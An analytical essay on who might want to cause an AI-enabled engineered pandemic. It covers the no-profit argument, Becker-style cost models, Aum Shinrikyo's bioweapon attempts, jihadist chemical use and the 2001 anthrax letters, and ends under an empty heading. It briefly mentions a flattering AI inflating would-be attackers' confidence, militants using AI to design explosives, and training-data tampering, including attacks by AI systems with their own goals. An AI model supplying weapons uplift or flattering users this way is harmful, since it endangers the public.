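# Who would gain from an AI-enabled pandemic? Profit and other motives for catastrophic misuse

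## The argument that nobody would profit from an engineered pandemic

An engineered pandemic is a widespread outbreak of a pathogen that someone built or altered in a laboratory. No case has been confirmed. Biologists and security officials worried about this long before current AI models, and the worry has grown as companies have released models that can answer technical questions in biology. In this field, "misuse" means that a person or organisation deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, and "uplift" means how much the system raises their chance of success.

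Much of the research on AI-enabled pandemics measures capability, meaning whether an AI model could guide an untrained person through work that normally takes a specialist. But an attack also needs somebody who wants to carry it out. According to the no-profit argument, a fairly common view among sceptics, almost nobody does, because mass killing earns the killer nothing. If the argument is right, more capable AI models might lead to a lot more fraud but hardly any more risk of a pandemic, and AI developers who spend heavily on preventing biological misuse are preparing for attacks that almost nobody wants to carry out.

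### The premises

People usually make the argument in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People with the skill, money or organisation to make a pandemic pathogen mostly want money, status or power.
2. A pandemic brings its maker none of these things, and it may kill the maker too.
3. Other crimes do bring them, with less work and a better chance of success.
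4. Therefore people who gain new abilities from AI will put them into other crimes.

Premise 3 is a claim about substitution, which means choosing another weapon or crime because it is easier, cheaper or surer.

Premise 1 is qualified by the word "mostly", so it supports only the conclusion that few capable people will attempt mass killing. With most crimes, few offenders means little harm, but a single release of a pathogen could in principle spread everywhere. Sceptics and their critics therefore often agree that the number of willing attackers is small but disagree about whether it is small enough. Premise 2 concerns only the pandemic itself. Somebody might still gain money or influence from threatening a pandemic, or from a funded programme to prepare for one.

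### Profit, strategy and omnicide

The strength of the argument depends on the attacker's motive. An attacker with a profit motive wants money or other material gain, including a career or a research budget. One with a strategic motive wants military or political advantage, as states and most armed groups do. One with an omnicidal motive wants to kill as many people as possible, or everyone, as an end in itself.

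Taken literally, the no-profit argument covers only the profit motive, but its defenders usually extend it to strategic actors. That extension has a respectable tradition behind it. The terrorism analyst Brian Jenkins often remarked that "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". A group that needs recruits, sympathisers or concessions has reasons to stop far short of a pandemic. *Weapons of mass impact*, a discussion of chemical and biological terrorism, pairs the remark with a reply from the weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker that such weapons might still appeal to groups that care more about mass casualties than about attention for a cause.

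The argument is harder to make about states. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published a collection of essays on how to make biological weapons unattractive to governments, and its editors complained that the question has received little rigorous study compared with nuclear deterrence. There would be no point in such work if every government already considered these weapons useless.

Premise 1 is false for people with an omnicidal motive, who either don't want money, status or power or want them less than the killing. The only remaining argument is that such people are rare and usually lack the means.

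### Crime as a calculation

Economists have a standard way of writing down this kind of reasoning. In 1968 Gary Becker proposed treating offenders as people who weigh gains against penalties much as anyone else does, and who commit a crime when it looks better than the alternatives. A simplified version of his model is:

expected gain = pB − qF − C

- p is the probability that the crime succeeds.
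- B is the benefit to the offender if it does.
- q is the probability that the authorities catch and punish the offender.
- F is the cost of that punishment to the offender, put into money.
- C is the cost of making the attempt, which the offender pays whether or not it works.

(Becker himself used p for the chance of conviction and worked with utility instead of dollars, but the logic is the same.)

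The formula leaves out the victims' losses because they are an externality, a cost that a person's action imposes on others and that he does not count in his own calculation. CTC Sentinel (2022), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that COVID-19 would cost the world economy $12.5 trillion through 2024. An attacker who caused a loss like that would receive none of it as income, and would count as a cost only the tiny part that hit him personally. So if a purely selfish criminal stays away from pandemics, he does so because pB is small and qF is large, not out of concern for the victims.

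An example with invented numbers shows how lopsided the sum can be. Suppose a criminal plans to extort $10m by threatening to start an outbreak. He has one chance in a thousand of making the threat credible and collecting the money. Governments would hunt hard for him, so he faces a 50% chance of punishment, which he values at a loss of $5m. Preparation costs $0.1m. His expected gain is:

0.001 × $10m − 0.5 × $5m − $0.1m = −$2.59m

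Now suppose the same person considers ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The table gives figures, also invented, for ransomware and for a version of the extortion plot in which AI has made success ten times as likely.

| Crime (all figures invented) | p | B | q | F | C | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak extortion | 0.1% | $10m | 50% | $5m | $0.1m | −$2.59m |
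| Outbreak extortion, p ten times higher | 1% | $10m | 50% | $5m | $0.1m | −$2.50m |
| Ransomware | 30% | $1m | 5% | $2m | $0.05m | +$0.15m |

Tenfold uplift hardly changes the extortionist's position. With these costs he needs a 26% chance of success to break even, and an AI system that raised his chances that high would probably already have made him a much better ransomware criminal. If these numbers are roughly right, the no-profit argument is correct about people who want money.

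It is a different matter for someone who values the harm itself. Write V for the value that this person places on a successful attack, and put it where B was. The person acts only if pV exceeds qF + C, which means only if

V > (qF + C) / p

With the same costs and the same one-in-a-thousand chance, the threshold is $2.6m divided by 0.001, or $2.6bn. Dollars are an awkward unit for this kind of wish, so it may help to compare V with F. The person would have to want success 520 times as much as he dreads the punishment. Hardly anyone wants anything that much, and I suspect the sceptics' view rests on a similar intuition.

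What victims can pay limits the extortionist's B, but only this person's own desires limit V. The threshold is also inversely proportional to p. If AI makes success ten times as likely, the threshold falls from $2.6bn to $260m, and the person needs to want success only 52 times as much as he dreads punishment. The extortionist with the same uplift still expects to lose $2.5m. How many new attackers a lower threshold would produce depends on how common such extreme wishes are, which the formula does not measure.

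The threshold also depends on punishment. Someone who expects to die in the attack, or does not care what happens afterwards, has an F close to zero. The threshold at the original odds is then C/p, or $100m, and the threat of prison does not raise it. People also act on the odds they believe they have. Someone who greatly overestimates their chances may make an attempt that has no prospect of working, so an AI model that flatters its users could lead to more attempts without more successes.

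### Why practitioners expect few attacks

People who work in biosecurity often apply the substitution argument to weapons. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera draws on interviews with professionals who have decades of laboratory experience and gives two broad reasons why biological attacks are rare: the weapons are hard to make, and they work poorly. An attacker cannot choose when a virus spreads or whom it reaches. Protecting one's own side in advance would take a vaccination programme, which is hard to hide. She argues that a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and more predictable for almost any practical goal.

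Olvera accepts that AI lowers some of the barriers to a biological attack, but argues that it gives bombers and hackers the same help with planning and coordination. Someone choosing between weapons wants the one that best suits the purpose, and if AI improves all of them, their ranking may not change. This is a useful correction to studies that measure only biological uplift, because a rise in p for one crime is a poor predictor of behaviour unless we also know how p changed for the alternatives.

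The historical record fits her account reasonably well. Olvera counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. *From pandemics to preparedness*, a review of biosecurity threats and technologies, reports 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 through 2019, less than one a year worldwide. Together, these counts suggest that people occasionally try and that nearly all of them fail to kill anyone. They are weaker evidence about pandemics, because anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so an attacker who picks it has not tried to start a pandemic.

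The analysts writing in CTC Sentinel thought that technology might increase the threat of bioterrorism, but that COVID-19 itself was unlikely to change it much, even though the pandemic showed the world how much damage a virus can do. One would expect the pandemic to have little effect if attackers already knew that disease kills people and had other reasons for choosing guns and bombs.

Olvera's argument rests on a weak assumption, which she states openly, that people who want to cause harm still weigh costs and benefits. Even if they do, the defects she lists matter only for certain purposes. A government that wants to win a war needs to control where a disease spreads, as does a militia whose families live nearby. Someone who wants to kill everyone would not mind uncontrolled spread, and could not achieve that goal with a bomb. For that person, the only remaining argument against the weapon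 is that it is hard to make, which AI might change.

Olvera herself names developments that could change the present balance. Pathogens that affected only people of a certain ancestry or sex, if they ever became feasible, would remove the objection about aim and raise B for some strategic actors. Severe economic disruption could increase the number of disgruntled people interested in such weapons. Robotics and automated laboratories could reduce the competence an attacker needs, which would raise p. Of these developments, only automation concerns capability as most AI evaluations use the term.

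### The Rees and Pinker bet

The best-known public disagreement on the subject is a wager between Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, and Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist at Harvard. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an article they wrote together, describes its history. Rees had predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that a single event of "bioterror or bioerror", beginning by the end of 2020, would cause a million casualties within six months. Bioerror means an accident with effects like those of an attack, and casualties included people who needed hospital treatment as well as the dead. Pinker took the bet in 2017, with a stake of $400 and the winnings going to charity.

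Pinker argued that doomsday predictions are easy to make and have so far been wrong, and that an extreme kind of event that has never happened is unlikely. He also argued that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have "the knowledge, skill, intelligence and discipline to engineer a superbug". To show how few want it, he wrote on Long Bets that if many people wanted to kill at random, there would be bombings and sabotage in every city every day. This is a better argument than the appeal to profit alone, because it relies on how rarely people use the easy ways to kill strangers that already exist, rather than on a theory of what criminals want.

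He also suggested that pessimists have an unfair advantage because audiences see them as serious and optimists as naive. Olvera similarly complains that advocacy groups have incentives to focus on worst cases. Both may be right about the tone of the debate, but their points don't help much in estimating how many people would attack.

The bet came due in January 2021, when COVID-19 had already far exceeded the threshold. The terms excluded natural outbreaks, so Pinker would have won if the virus had come from animals, as most experts then believed. He and Rees agreed to wait because they could not rule out a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan, and by June 2021 they thought the question might never be settled. It remains in dispute. *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* (Klepper, 2025) reported that the agency favoured a laboratory origin but had low confidence in its finding.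 In Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 members of a World Health Organization advisory group wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, as their June 2025 report had concluded. Ridley, a science writer, expected Rees to pay but thought this would be the wrong result. The bet seems not to have been settled since.

The bet is a poor test of the no-profit argument. Rees would also win if the cause were a laboratory accident, with nobody having wanted to kill, and neither of the two main accounts of COVID-19 involves an attack. The points on which the two men agree are more useful. Both hold that governments, and even terrorist groups with specific aims, will always be wary of releasing a pathogen because nobody can predict how far it will spread. Both see the nightmare as a "deranged loner" with expertise in biotechnology who does not care whom he infects. Pinker stresses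 that lone geniuses rarely achieve great technical feats and that complicated plots tend to collapse through mishaps, incompetence, betrayal or surveillance. Rees answers that even one success is too many if the damage spreads around the world.

The unpredictability of disease alone makes it hard to justify confidence that strategic actors will "always" hold back, because states have sometimes accepted large risks to their own people. But the agreement does clarify that the disagreement about individuals concerns a very small number multiplied by a very large loss.

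### How much comfort the record gives

Before Pinker took the bet, Inglesby and Relman (2015) had already answered his point about events that have never happened. In *How likely is it that biological agents will be used deliberately*, they argued that the absence of biological warfare in recent history is not enough reason to dismiss the possibility that terrorists or nations might acquire and use dangerous pathogens. They were writing about gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property and sometimes makes it more transmissible or harmful, and they wanted the people debating such experiments to take deliberate use more seriously.

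Some arithmetic supports them. If the chance of a deliberate pandemic is the same every year, fifty years without one is good evidence against a yearly chance above about 6%, because at 6% the probability of going that long without one would be less than one in twenty. But the record cannot distinguish a yearly chance of 1% from one of 0.001%, and the dispute is about which is closer to the truth. The calculation also assumes a constant chance, which people worried about AI reject.

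In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the general mistake the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They sort possible catastrophes into events that have happened, events that people have imagined but not seen, and events that nobody has yet imagined. An analyst who counts only past events misses the last two groups. As a remedy, they propose that one group write detailed scenarios while insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely and how costly each would be. They expect this to restrain alarm as well as complacency, since a scenario may turn out to be implausible when someone has to spell it out step by step. An engineered pandemic is easy to imagine, but it is much less clear whether a detailed scenario, including a believable person who starts it, would be plausible.

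### When a few people are enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that the rarity of bad motives may offer no lasting protection. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he considered the possibility that some level of technology would destabilise civilisation by default, giving the example of do-it-yourself biology tools that let anybody with basic training kill millions. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe explained the idea through an imaginary history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household items. They argued that some fraction of any large population, which they call the apocalyptic residual, would use it.

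The residual includes more than people who want to kill everyone. Bostrom and van der Merwe also count people acting from ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge or delusion, and people running an extortion plot. On their account, then, a profit motive could contribute to catastrophe if the weapon were easy enough to make that an extortionist could expect to profit.

They also claim that halving the residual would not halve the risk, because a single person might be able to do all the damage. Whether this is true depends on how easily one person could succeed with the weapon. If N people try independently and each has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If 1,000 people (another invented figure) each have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one success is over 99.99%, and cutting the number to 500 still leaves it above 99%. If each person instead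 has one chance in 100,000, the total risk is about 1%, and halving the number of people reduces it to about 0.5%.

Scarcity of motive therefore protects people, roughly in proportion to the scarcity, until the weapon becomes easy to make. Pinker and Bostrom can both be right, about different levels of technology, and the practical question is how far AI moves the world from one level to the other. The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubted that the world has moved much. People often warn that guns, germs, computer hacking and the like allow ever smaller groups to do ever more damage, he wrote, but he had yet to see anyone produce a data series showing such a trend. His request for data is fair, although data on past damage would be slow to reveal a recent change in what people could do.

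*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) examines the hypothesis that an AI model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, and so greatly expand the number of people able to produce and use them. In Pinker's multiplication, people with the skill to engineer a pathogen and people who wish to kill at random are both small groups that hardly overlap. An AI adviser could increase the overlap by supplying the skill to people who already have the wish, even if it made no one more murderous.

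In September 2024 Karnofsky thought that even the best models probably lacked this ability, but those models are now two years old. He proposed that developers commit in advance to stronger protections if a model acquires it. The ideal test would give a weapons task to determined, reasonably talented people without deep expertise, let some of them use the AI model, and compare their success with that of a control group. He noted that nobody could run this experiment and that researchers must use harmless approximations instead. Even a perfect version would measure only p. The participants would be following instructions, so the results wouldn't show how many people would attempt such a thing on their own initiative.

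### The same reasoning in threat models

Security analysts already use a form of the no-profit argument when they decide which attackers to plan for. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) studied secret tampering with AI systems, such as by planting false or malicious material in a model's training data. Such tampering could make a model perform badly or serve the attacker's interests. They left cybercriminals and other financially motivated groups off their list of main threats because they judged that tampering pays little compared with ransomware or data theft and takes more technical skill than the return would justify. Premise 3 applies the same reasoning to engineered pandemics.

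Banerjee and Aarne list four kinds of attacker: nation-states, insiders, terrorist organisations and AI systems that have developed their own goals. They rate nation-states the most likely because of their strategic incentives, resources and past operations. They also consider what each attacker has to lose. States risk diplomatic damage and retaliation, insiders risk prosecution, and foreign terrorist groups risk a response that could destroy them. Banerjee and Aarne take the financial calculation seriously but still find a serious threat, because ruling out attackers who want money leaves those with other motives.

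Banerjee and Aarne also allow for a financial exception. If investment firms relied on AI models for trading advice, someone could buy certain shares, bias a model in favour of them and sell after the price rose. Banerjee and Aarne think the scheme is too uncertain, too visible to regulators and too laborious to attract many criminals. But the profit would come from the market rather than from the victim of the tampering, and a simple comparison with ransomware leaves out that source of income.

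## Aum Shinrikyo and other groups that considered mass killing

Aum Shinrikyo is the closest thing on record to a rich organisation with an omnicidal motive. This Japanese religious group tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, failed, and then killed about 20 people with the nerve agent sarin. Much of what outsiders know about the biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, interviewed imprisoned members of the group's leadership, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had paid more attention to the chemical weapons, because those had killed people, so the study relies on what convicted men remembered well over a decade after the events. Japan executed the group's leader and twelve followers in 2018, so researchers can no longer question the main witnesses.

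### What the leaders wanted

Shoko Asahara, a partially sighted acupuncturist, founded Aum as a yoga school in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. It had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how its beliefs changed. In 1985 Asahara predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only members would survive, and finally that they should hasten it. The group's violence also grew in stages. After a follower accidentally drowned in late 1988, members secretly burned the body. They killed the dead man's best friend when he tried to leave the group, and some months later they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son.

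Bleek thinks Japan's 1990 parliamentary election was the turning point. Until that year, Asahara had sought power in a fairly ordinary way. Aum spent millions of dollars on its campaign and won hardly any votes. Asahara then ordered his followers to acquire botulinum toxin, because one of them had told him it was the most potent poison.

The word "omnicidal" fits Aum only roughly, since members expected to survive. Its leaders also had practical uses for their weapons. Their targets in 1990 included the headquarters of a rival religious group. The first big sarin attack, in Matsumoto in 1994, was meant to kill judges hearing a case against Aum, and the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway was partly meant to disrupt a police investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Cult a Threat to U.S., Panel Told* reports that a US Senate investigator quoted Japanese sources as saying the group might have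 tried to start a war between Japan and the United States. Aum seems to have had both strategic and apocalyptic aims, and it is hard to say which prompted a given attack.

Aum used money as a means to these ends. Followers' donations and the group's businesses supported about two dozen properties in Japan and offices in three other countries. In a 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center, the journalist Peter Bergen puts the donations at hundreds of millions of dollars. One estimate is that Aum spent about $60m in today's money on weapons, out of a fortune of $0.5bn to $2bn. Both figures are rough, but they imply that Aum put between 3% and 12% of its wealth into weapons that would never earn money back. In Becker's terms, the money paid for C, the cost of the attempt, and B did not include income.

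Aum's scientists are a harder case for the no-profit argument than their leader. The scientists may well have wanted status, as premise 1 assumes, but Asahara conferred it, and he wanted weapons. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a report on the launch of the Danzig study, mentions that senior members exaggerated the progress of their preferred projects to win his favour. Employees of any large organisation might do the same, and a weapons programme can advance the careers of the people working on it even if it earns the organisation nothing.

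Members also took part out of loyalty to Asahara. Danzig told VICE about Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor who worked on the biological weapons and had taken part in the murder of the lawyer's family. Nakagawa was anguished afterwards and went to Asahara, who had him confined in a small cell for a month with videos of Asahara preaching. Nakagawa said he never thought about the murder again. About a dozen members of the inner circle committed the crimes. Bleek suggests that each crime weakened their inhibitions about the next, and that breaking the law made it hard for them to leave.

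Aum's leader, Asahara, wanted to kill at random, and over several years he turned people with scientific training into killers. The group therefore did not need the rare individual Pinker describes, who already has both the skill and the wish. A group that can do this is more dangerous than the number of murderous scientists would suggest, but it needs a leader with unusual power over his followers.

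### The failure with biology and the switch to sarin

Aum worked seriously on two biological agents, botulinum toxin and anthrax. The table lists its main attempts to use them, followed by the two sarin attacks that killed people.

| Year | Weapon | Target | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Botulinum toxin (attempted) | Two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace, a rival religious group | 0 |
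| 1993 | Anthrax (attempted) | Residents of Tokyo | 0 |
| 1993 | Botulinum toxin (attempted) | Individuals and a subway station | 0 |
| June 1994 | Sarin | Judges in Matsumoto | 8, including a victim who died in 2008 |
| March 1995 | Sarin | Tokyo subway | 13 or 14, depending on the count |

Danzig and colleagues estimated from members' accounts that Aum had produced about 450 metric tons of liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin. One member fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness. Bleek thinks both programmes most likely failed because the group never had a strain capable of doing harm. He adds that the group would probably have failed anyway, because it was also poorly equipped for each of the later stages. The head of the programme had trained as a virologist and had little experience with bacteria.

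Police also slowed the work, mostly without knowing it. In late 1990 they arrested three of Aum's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The group expected a raid to follow and dismantled its weapons facilities. Danzig and colleagues call the police pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax", but it still led the leaders to shelve their programmes several times.

Aum had been working on chemical weapons at the same time, and it turned to them as its biological attacks kept failing. Danzig and colleagues conclude that chemical weapons are probably more accessible than biological ones to groups like this. At the launch of the study, Danzig explained that a trained chemist can follow written instructions, whereas growing bacteria takes practical experience that the group's specialists did not have. Asahara, too, decided that other weapons worked better, and that the United States had deliberately exaggerated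 the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his away from them.

This was substitution, as the no-profit argument predicts, but Aum did not choose the cheapest and most reliable weapon. Tucker observes in *Toxic Terror* that the subway attack probably killed fewer people than a conventional bombing would have. The group owned assault rifles and a military helicopter. Its members were also interested in plasma guns and earthquake machines, and they bought land in Australia where they hoped to find uranium. Olvera's picture of attackers who compare weapons by cost and reliability describes only part of this behaviour. Asahara gave up on biology because three years of attempts had failed, but he still preferred exotic weapons to ordinary ones.

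The switch is therefore less reassuring about the future than it seems. Unlike a criminal who prefers ransomware because it pays, Aum switched only because one way of killing people was too difficult, and a group like it could switch back.

Some invented numbers show how this might happen. Suppose a group cares only about how many people it kills. A sarin attack has a 50% chance of killing 20 people, and a biological attack has a one in 10,000 chance of killing 10,000. On average the sarin attack kills ten people and the biological attack kills one, so the group chooses sarin. If AI made the sarin attack certain to succeed, its average toll would rise only to 20. The biological attack would equal that once its chance of success reached one in 500. Olvera is right that AI helps with other weapons too, but a weapon that almost never works has much more room to improve than one that already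 works fairly well.

It is unclear whether AI would have helped Aum that much. A model that answers technical questions might have helped the group find some of its mistakes earlier. It would have been less useful for the practical skill that both Bleek and Danzig emphasise, and of no use against subordinates who lied to their leader about their results. Bleek also thinks Aum would have failed at several separate stages, so advice that solved one problem would have left the others in place.

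### Al-Qaeda, Islamic State and the people they claim to defend

Al-Qaeda's leaders wanted weapons of mass destruction, or at least wanted their enemies to think they had them. Before the 11 September 2001 attacks, Osama bin Laden met a Pakistani nuclear scientist and claimed to have material for a bomb, which was almost certainly untrue. That November he told a journalist that al-Qaeda held chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Deterrence is a strategic motive, and Asahara seems unlikely to have claimed it. In 2003 a militant Saudi cleric issued a religious ruling permitting the use of such weapons against large numbers of American civilians.

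The weapons these groups and their offshoots used were much cruder. Bergen describes a series of chlorine bombs that al-Qaeda in Iraq set off in 2006 and 2007. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the network, recalled that people died from the explosions but nobody died from the chlorine. Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, used chlorine dozens of times and made weak mustard gas between 2015 and 2017. At the time, it had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's. Several people linked to one group or the other also tried to make ricin, a plant poison, but none managed to use it.

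None of these agents spreads from person to person, and neither does anthrax, which al-Qaeda had begun working on in Afghanistan before 2001. A common explanation is that such groups depend on the people in whose name they fight for recruits, money and shelter, and a contagious disease would sooner or later reach those people. *Weapons of mass impact* adds that an outbreak would be hard to control, a problem Olvera also raises. For Islamic State the problem would have been immediate, because an epidemic would have killed its own fighters and the people it taxed. Al-Qaeda claimed to defend Muslims everywhere, so it could not have counted on an outbreak in New York staying away from its supporters.

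The explanation is plausible, but the weapons these groups used are only weak evidence for it. Chlorine was easy to find in Iraq, where people use it to treat water, so an armed group would probably have used it whatever it thought about epidemics. The record would also look the same whether a leader had forbidden work on contagious agents or the group's staff could not have done it. Both groups also killed a great many Muslims with ordinary bombs, so their concern for the people they claimed to represent had limits.

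If a constituency is what restrains groups from mass killing, a group without one should be willing to attack its own country indiscriminately. Aum had almost no constituency after 1990, when Japanese voters rejected it, and its doctrine dismissed everyone outside the group. It then sprayed what it believed to be deadly agents around the capital, where many of its own members lived.

The constituency explanation is better at predicting whom a group will kill than which agent it will use. Aum had nobody to protect, yet it chose anthrax and botulinum toxin, which don't spread between people, just like the weapons chosen by groups that had millions of people to consider. Some accounts say Aum was also interested in Ebola, which is contagious, but Bleek counts only anthrax and botulinum toxin as serious efforts. Asahara seems to have chosen botulinum toxin simply because somebody told him it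 was strong, and he may never have thought about contagion. It would therefore be unwise to assume that a future group like Aum would avoid contagious agents.

A recent example suggests that groups with local support use new technology for familiar purposes. In a study published in July 2026, which Bergen summarises, the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and members of Islamic State had trained them in person. None of it involved weapons of mass destruction. Olvera would expect this of people who want to win a war in the region where they live.

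### Rare and incompetent, or only unlucky

One comforting reading of this history is that groups that want to kill on a large scale are extremely rare, and that the isolation and obedience that make a group want an apocalypse also make it bad at science. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, wrote that Aum was the only group that had tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents, and that it had failed despite impressive resources. Islamic State had more people and its own territory, but made nothing more advanced than poor-quality mustard gas. Bergen himself concludes from the years after 2001 that the barriers were too high for terrorists.

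The count of such groups may be too low, because others may have tried and failed without being detected. The authorities did not notice Aum's botulinum attacks in 1990. In 1993, neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. If Aum had given up in 1993, its biological programme might never have come to light.

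Even a complete count would leave the true frequency of such groups very uncertain. If they appear at random, one case in the 36 years since 1990 is compatible with anything from about one every six years to one every 1,400 years (95% confidence interval).

Danzig takes the more worrying view. He compared the threat from cults to Russian roulette, since most of them follow bizarre ideas that lead nowhere "and then one of those chambers turns out to be loaded". He was struck by Aum's persistence in returning to biological weapons after repeated failures that would have discouraged most organisations. Bleek attributes these failures as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that other groups may be less inept. In October 1995, seven months after the subway attack, staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *Global Proliferation of Weapons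 of Mass Destruction* that Aum still had substantial assets and thousands of devotees.

The two readings are compatible, because one concerns how often such a group appears and the other concerns how likely it is to succeed. Suppose the world produces one group like Aum each generation. If each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected wait for one is a hundred generations. If better tools raise that chance to 20%, the expected wait falls to five generations, even though no more groups want to kill than before.

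With better tools, Aum could have killed thousands of people with anthrax and still not have started a pandemic. To start one, the group would also have had to choose a contagious agent, knowing that it might infect its own members. Asahara's teaching that only his followers would survive the apocalypse might have made that choice easier.

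## The 2001 anthrax letters and the ways an attack could pay

Premise 2 of the no-profit argument is that a pandemic brings its maker no money, status or power. Nobody is known to have made one, so the premise can only be tested against smaller crimes. The most important of these are the anthrax letters of 2001, which the US government blames on a scientist whose career depended on an anthrax vaccine. If the government is right, the attack was at least partly for profit, in the broad sense that includes a career.

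### The case against Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and to news organisations in New York and Florida. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), at least 22 people fell ill and five of them died, including two postal workers in Washington. About 10,000 other people took antibiotics as a precaution, and spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and commercial mailrooms. The letters carried the date of the 11 September attacks and slogans meant to suggest an Islamist author.

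Early on, investigators searched business records and stock-market filings for any company that might have mailed the letters for financial gain, and looked for suspects in the drug, pesticide and veterinary industries. They ruled out nearly everyone. In 2007 genetic tests led them to a flask of spores at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist there, had created and maintained the spores. He had also worked alone in the laboratory late at night shortly before each mailing, which he had not done before and could not explain to the investigators' satisfaction.

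The Department of Justice traces Ivins's motive mainly to his work. He had spent more than 20 years on anthrax vaccines, and by the summer of 2001 that work was in trouble. The company that made the military's vaccine could not meet the required potency standard, and Ivins's institute had only one approved batch left. Without up-to-date vaccinations, he would not have been allowed to handle anthrax. His managers were thinking of moving him to another disease, and one of them recalled him protesting, "I am an anthrax researcher! This is what I do." Critics were also blaming the vaccine for Gulf War veterans' illnesses, and he took this personally.

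Prosecutors also said he had serious mental health problems. He wrote to a former colleague about paranoid and delusional thoughts, and his antidepressant prescription doubled shortly before the mailings. A court-ordered panel later reviewed his psychiatric history. The panel thought he wanted to take revenge on imagined enemies, including the news media, raise his own importance and rescue his research, the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* reported.

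Ivins also had a possible financial interest. The Los Angeles Times' *Suspect stood to gain from anthrax panic* reported that he was a co-inventor on two patents for a newer, genetically engineered anthrax vaccine. An executive familiar with the deal said Ivins could have earned "tens of thousands of dollars, but not millions" if the vaccine had sold. This is a weak motive for murder, because in 2001 the vaccine had no large buyer and the government contract that might have produced royalties was three years away. The prosecutors' section on motive does not mention the patents.

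The career motive is more plausible, but it doesn't fully explain the letters. Other people at the institute worked on the same troubled vaccines and presumably worried about their jobs, and nobody has shown that any of them mailed anthrax. If Ivins sent the letters, the threat to his career probably mattered because of his illness and grudges, which most scientists in his position don't have.

### Doubts about his guilt

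The case never went to court because Ivins took an overdose in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, and died a few days later. His lawyer maintained that he was innocent. Rush Holt, the congressman for the part of New Jersey where the letters were posted, said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters* that he did not think the FBI's evidence would stand up in court. Investigators had earlier been wrong about another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom they publicly treated as a person of interest. The government later paid him $5.8m to settle his lawsuit.

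The scientific evidence is weaker than prosecutors first suggested. The FBI asked the National Research Council to review it. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the review found genetic similarities between the spores in the letters and those in Ivins's flask, consistent with the FBI's view that the mailed spores descended from the flask. But the FBI had not properly explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising independently. The review did not consider whether Ivins was guilty.

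GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the genetic tests were generally sound but that the FBI had lacked a common framework for developing them. PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* highlighted a further criticism, that nobody had established how reliable the mutations were as markers of origin.

Ivins remains the most likely culprit, because the case against him doesn't rest on the genetic evidence alone. His motive is less certain, because he never confessed and investigators inferred it from emails and interviews. The case therefore shows only that a career motive for a biological attack is plausible.

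### What the letters did for vaccines and budgets

Anthrax research benefited from the letters, whoever sent them. Within a few months, regulators approved the older vaccine even though it did not meet the original potency standard. Ivins had helped to fix its production problems, and in 2003 he and two colleagues received the Defense Department's highest honour for civilians. Prosecutors conceded that he could hardly have expected the award.

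In 2004 the government gave VaxGen, a Californian company, an $877m contract for 75 million doses of the newer vaccine. CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota, reports that the government cancelled the contract in December 2006, after VaxGen missed a deadline because the vaccine was unstable. Neither VaxGen nor Ivins received anything under the contract.

Federal funding for bioweapons prevention and defence rose from $1.3bn in the 2001 fiscal year to $5.0bn in 2002 and $7.2bn in 2004, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. By 2014, according to *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, the government had put about $79bn into civilian biodefence. Part of the increase was a response to the hijackings of 11 September rather than to the letters. Sell and Watson (2013) calculated that 88% of the civilian biodefence budget proposed for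 2014 would go to programmes that also served other goals, such as general public health.

Even so, after the attack killed five people, the main suspect's field received billions of dollars a year. He would have needed only a tiny share of that money to keep his job.

### Money as a motive in other biological crimes

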